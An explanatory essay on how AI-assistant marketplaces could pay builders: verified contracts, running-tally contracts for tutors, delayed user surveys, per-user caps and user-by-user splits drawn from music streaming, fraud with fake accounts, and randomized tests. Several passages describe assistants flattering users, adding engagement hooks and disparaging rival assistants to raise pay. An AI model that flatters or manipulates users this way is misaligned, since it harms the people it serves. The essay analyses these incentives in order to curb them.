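Checking every result would make the rule safer but more expensive. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment that used payment to encourage an AI provider to choose the best of three models. A response's length was a free clue to which model had written it, and comparing the response with one from an expensive model gave a better one. The best contract paid 3 cents for a long response without checking it, and 47 cents for a short one that passed a check. This left the customer 14% better off than paying by length alone.

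Length would be a bad clue for a marketplace to use, because builders would pad their replies. But a platform could use the same idea to pay for routine tax answers automatically and send those with unusually large deductions to an accountant. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) assumes that the customer knows how each model's scores are distributed and that the distribution doesn't change. Builders can rewrite their assistants, so the platform would have to keep updating its rule.

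A tutor's work has no obvious end, so the platform would need a payment that stays fair whenever the student stops. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) finds that the best contracts for open-ended services can follow a running tally of evidence that the provider is doing good work. Suppose students pass 80% of exercises with a careful tutor and 60% with a careless one. Each pass multiplies the tally by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. For the careless tutor, the average multiplier is

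$$0.6 \times 1.33 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.$$

So the careless tutor gains nothing, on average, by prolonging the lessons, while the careful tutor's tally grows by about 17% per exercise. The builder could still cheat by setting easy exercises, so the platform would have to choose the exercises itself.

### Paying for what users think later

A platform could ask users a month later whether their time with an assistant was well spent, much as YouTube surveys viewers. How it uses the answers matters a great deal. Suppose a hook raises the pirate's messages by half but lowers the share of users who later approve from 80% to 60%. If the platform multiplies messages by approval, the builder's pay changes by a factor of

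$$1.5 \times \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 1.125,$$

so the hook still pays. Approval would have to fall below about 53% to make it unprofitable. If the platform instead paid a fixed amount for each user who approves, the same hook would cost the builder a quarter of the income.

Small builders' pay would depend heavily on luck. If a quarter of the pirate's 200 users answered, an approval rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. At the same response rate, an assistant with 20 users would get only five answers.

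As with YouTube's surveys, waiting before asking users for a rating helps detect regret more than flattery, because a user may still be happy with a wrong tax answer a month later. Flattery from an AI tutor is easier to catch, since students usually learn at the next exam how much they know. But the users who depend most on an AI companion may also give it the highest ratings.

### A few heavy users and many light ones

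The two remaining rules still pay for usage but limit how much money one person's use can direct. Suppose a store has two assistants and 1,000 subscribers, who each contribute $2 to a pool. Fifty heavy users each send 3,000 messages a month, 90% of them to the pirate captain. The other 950 users each send 40 messages, 30 of them to the bookkeeping assistant. Under the cap, the platform counts at most 300 messages per user and divides them between the assistants in proportion to that user's activity.

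| | Plain pool | Cap per user | User-by-user split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that heavy users direct | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| Pirate captain's pay | $1,537 | $868 | $565 |
| Bookkeeping assistant's pay | $463 | $1,132 | $1,435 |
| Pirate's gain if each heavy user sends it 1,000 more messages | $97 | $14 | $2.50 |
| Pirate's gain if each light user sends it 10 more messages | $22 | $172 | $285 |

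Both alternatives remove most of the reward for keeping heavy users chatting all night, but they make light users much more valuable to builders. Under the split, ten more messages raise the pirate's share of a light user's $2 from 25% to 40%, and a hook that does this to all 950 light users earns about 13 times as much as under the plain pool. Ten extra messages a month are probably much less harmful than 1,000, so the split should still reduce compulsive use. It may do less to discourage flattery, which can win over a casual user in a few replies.

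The split also rewards a builder for drawing users away from other assistants. A pirate assistant that disparages a bookkeeping assistant could earn its builder as much as one that tells better stories. Once someone uses only the pirate, further messages earn the builder nothing more, though the builder still needs that person to stay subscribed.

The French music service Deezer uses a cap similar to the one in the example. It counts each user's listening as at most 1,000 streams a month, and Deezer says the average user plays 600. According to Complete Music Update (2025), once a user passes the cap, each of their streams counts for less, so if someone plays 2,000, each counts as half. Artists therefore still compete for a larger share of that person's listening.

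A marketplace could instead cap what each builder earns from each user. If it paid half a cent per message for up to 100 messages, the pirate's builder would earn 50 cents from a devoted fan's first 100 messages and nothing from later ones. The cap would have to cover all of a builder's assistants together, or the builder could get around it by publishing other members of the pirate's crew as separate assistants.

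### What music services have learned

The closest studies of a user-by-user split concern music. *Music streaming* (2021), a report by France's national music center (CNM), used Deezer's data from 2019. Heavy listeners were 31% of users and directed 69% of royalties under the pool, but would direct only 31% under the split. The ten most popular artists would lose 17.2% of their royalties. Artists outside the top 10,000 would gain 5.2% on average, or less than €10 a year each. A split would therefore do little for most small builders if usage were as uneven as in music.

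Moreau et al., in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, simulated the change with 890 million streams from 154,505 users. The split moved money away from superstars, new releases, and rap and hip-hop. They also tested an "artist-centric" system, which gives extra weight to professional artists, but it didn't significantly raise those artists' pay. Jensen and Wikström (2025), in *Expectation Meets Reality*, compared five alternatives and found that systems with a clear principle for dividing money were generally more successful than those meant to favor a particular group.

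SoundCloud, another music service, adopted a user-by-user split in 2021. Music Week's *SoundCloud marks one year of user-centric royalties with Fan-Powered Friday* reports the company's claim that its independent artists earn 60% more on average than they would under a pool. The split only changes how the money is divided, so if the total stayed the same, other artists must have earned less.

These results show who gains from the new rule if listening stays the same, but not whether musicians wrote different songs because of it. A marketplace would most need to know whether a new payment rule changes what its builders make.

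The split would cost somewhat more to run. Deezer told CNM that developing it had taken about 240 days of engineers' work, and Spotify expected its operating costs to rise by 2–3%. An agent marketplace that already records each user's messages might find the split easier to run.

A split also makes fake users less profitable. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pool can pay more for a fake user than the subscription costs, while a split can't. The paper describes the case of Michael Smith, a musician criminally charged with using over a thousand bot accounts to collect more than $10 million in royalties.

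In the example store, suppose a builder with no real users pays $10 for an account and has it send 3,000 messages to a new assistant. The account earns the builder about $31 under the plain pool, $11 under the cap and $2 under the split. Yu defends the pool by arguing that fraud is profitable only if the platform fails to notice very heavy fake use, which in this store means more than about 940 messages per account. Yu also suggests blending the pool and the split. The fake account would lose money if no more than about 27% of the payments were based on the pool and the rest on the split.

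A split could still lead to new forms of fraud. CNM warns that people might target light or inactive accounts, such as unused places in a family plan. These accounts are attractive for the same reason light users are valuable in the table.

### What builders and users could lose

An advantage of paying by usage is that any builder can earn a little without persuading a customer to buy their assistant or a committee to approve it. If a platform spent $10,000 a month on 100 fixed licenses, every other builder would earn nothing. The marketplace could then lose variety, as YouTube did when it stopped paying small video makers.

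Charging users directly would also hurt free tools with many occasional users. Suppose a spreadsheet helper has 20,000 users who each send three messages a month. At half a cent per message, its builder earns $300. If the builder has to charge $1 a month instead and 1% of users pay, income falls to $200 and 19,800 people lose the tool. Under a user-by-user split, the same tool might earn more than before, so a platform can reduce the reward for heavy use without abandoning free tools.

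A platform might also pay bonuses for original work. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models creators who can either make something themselves or have AI generate it at no cost. The AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. If demand for a kind of content is $p$ and supply is $q$, each item earns in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha},$$

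where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an item earns twice as much if demand is four times supply as it does if the two are equal. A flat bonus for everything above a revenue threshold therefore encourages people to fill the gaps, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI.

All assistants use AI, so the closest parallel in a marketplace is a builder who studies dentists' accounts instead of publishing another general bookkeeping assistant. But the model measures engagement and profit, not whether users are better off, so a pirate chatbot with obsessive fans could also qualify for the bonus. Builders just below the threshold would have a strong reason to reach it by any means. Yu finds a similar problem in Spotify's rule that a track must have 1,000 streams in a year to earn royalties. In Yu's model, a moderate threshold either fails to deter fraud or leads cheats to fake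 enough streams to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off.

### Testing a rule before adopting it

A platform could test how builders respond to a new payment rule by randomly assigning some of them to it and keeping the others on the old one. It should assign builders rather than users, because a builder normally makes one assistant for all users. It should also balance the groups by type of assistant and earlier usage, and save a copy of every assistant before announcing the test.

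Each group needs its own fund. If both shared one pool, a successful engagement hook in one group would lower pay in the other and could push those builders to add hooks too. The funds should pay equally well, so that the platform doesn't mistake the effect of more money for the effect of the payment rule. Users would still move between the groups' assistants, and builders could copy each other. Assigning whole languages or countries to each rule would reduce this problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

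The platform could then run the same simulated conversations with the old and new versions of each assistant, using the same underlying model. This would show whether builders had added pleas or flattery. To learn whether users were better off, the platform would have to follow people who were already using the assistants when the test began, including those who later left. Otherwise an assistant's average could rise just because the users it had upset were no longer counted.

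Eight weeks later, an accountant could check a sample of the tax helper's answers, and the tutor's students could take a test without its help. Users of the companion could report their sleep, their time with friends, and whether they had used it more than they wanted.

The test would need many builders. Suppose the share of users who say their time was well spent averages 70% and varies between assistants with a standard deviation of 20 points. If 30 users of each assistant answer, chance adds another 8.4 points of variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, each group needs about

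$$16 \times \frac{20^2 + 8.4^2}{5^2} \approx 300$$

builders. Even with unlimited answers from users, it would need 256, because most of the variation is between assistants. At $1 per answer, surveying two groups of 300 would cost $18,000.

Builders also need time to notice what the new rule rewards. Since a slow assistant can out-earn a quick one for about two years, the platform should keep some builders in their original groups well after the first results. It should also choose in advance the measure of user welfare it will use to compare the rules. Otherwise, if the results were mixed, a platform that profits from long chats could easily choose the measure that favored its current rule.

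Some builders would lose income through no fault of their own. The platform could compensate them with a lump sum based on what they earned before the test. If it instead topped up their pay each month to the old level, they would have little reason to respond to the new rule.
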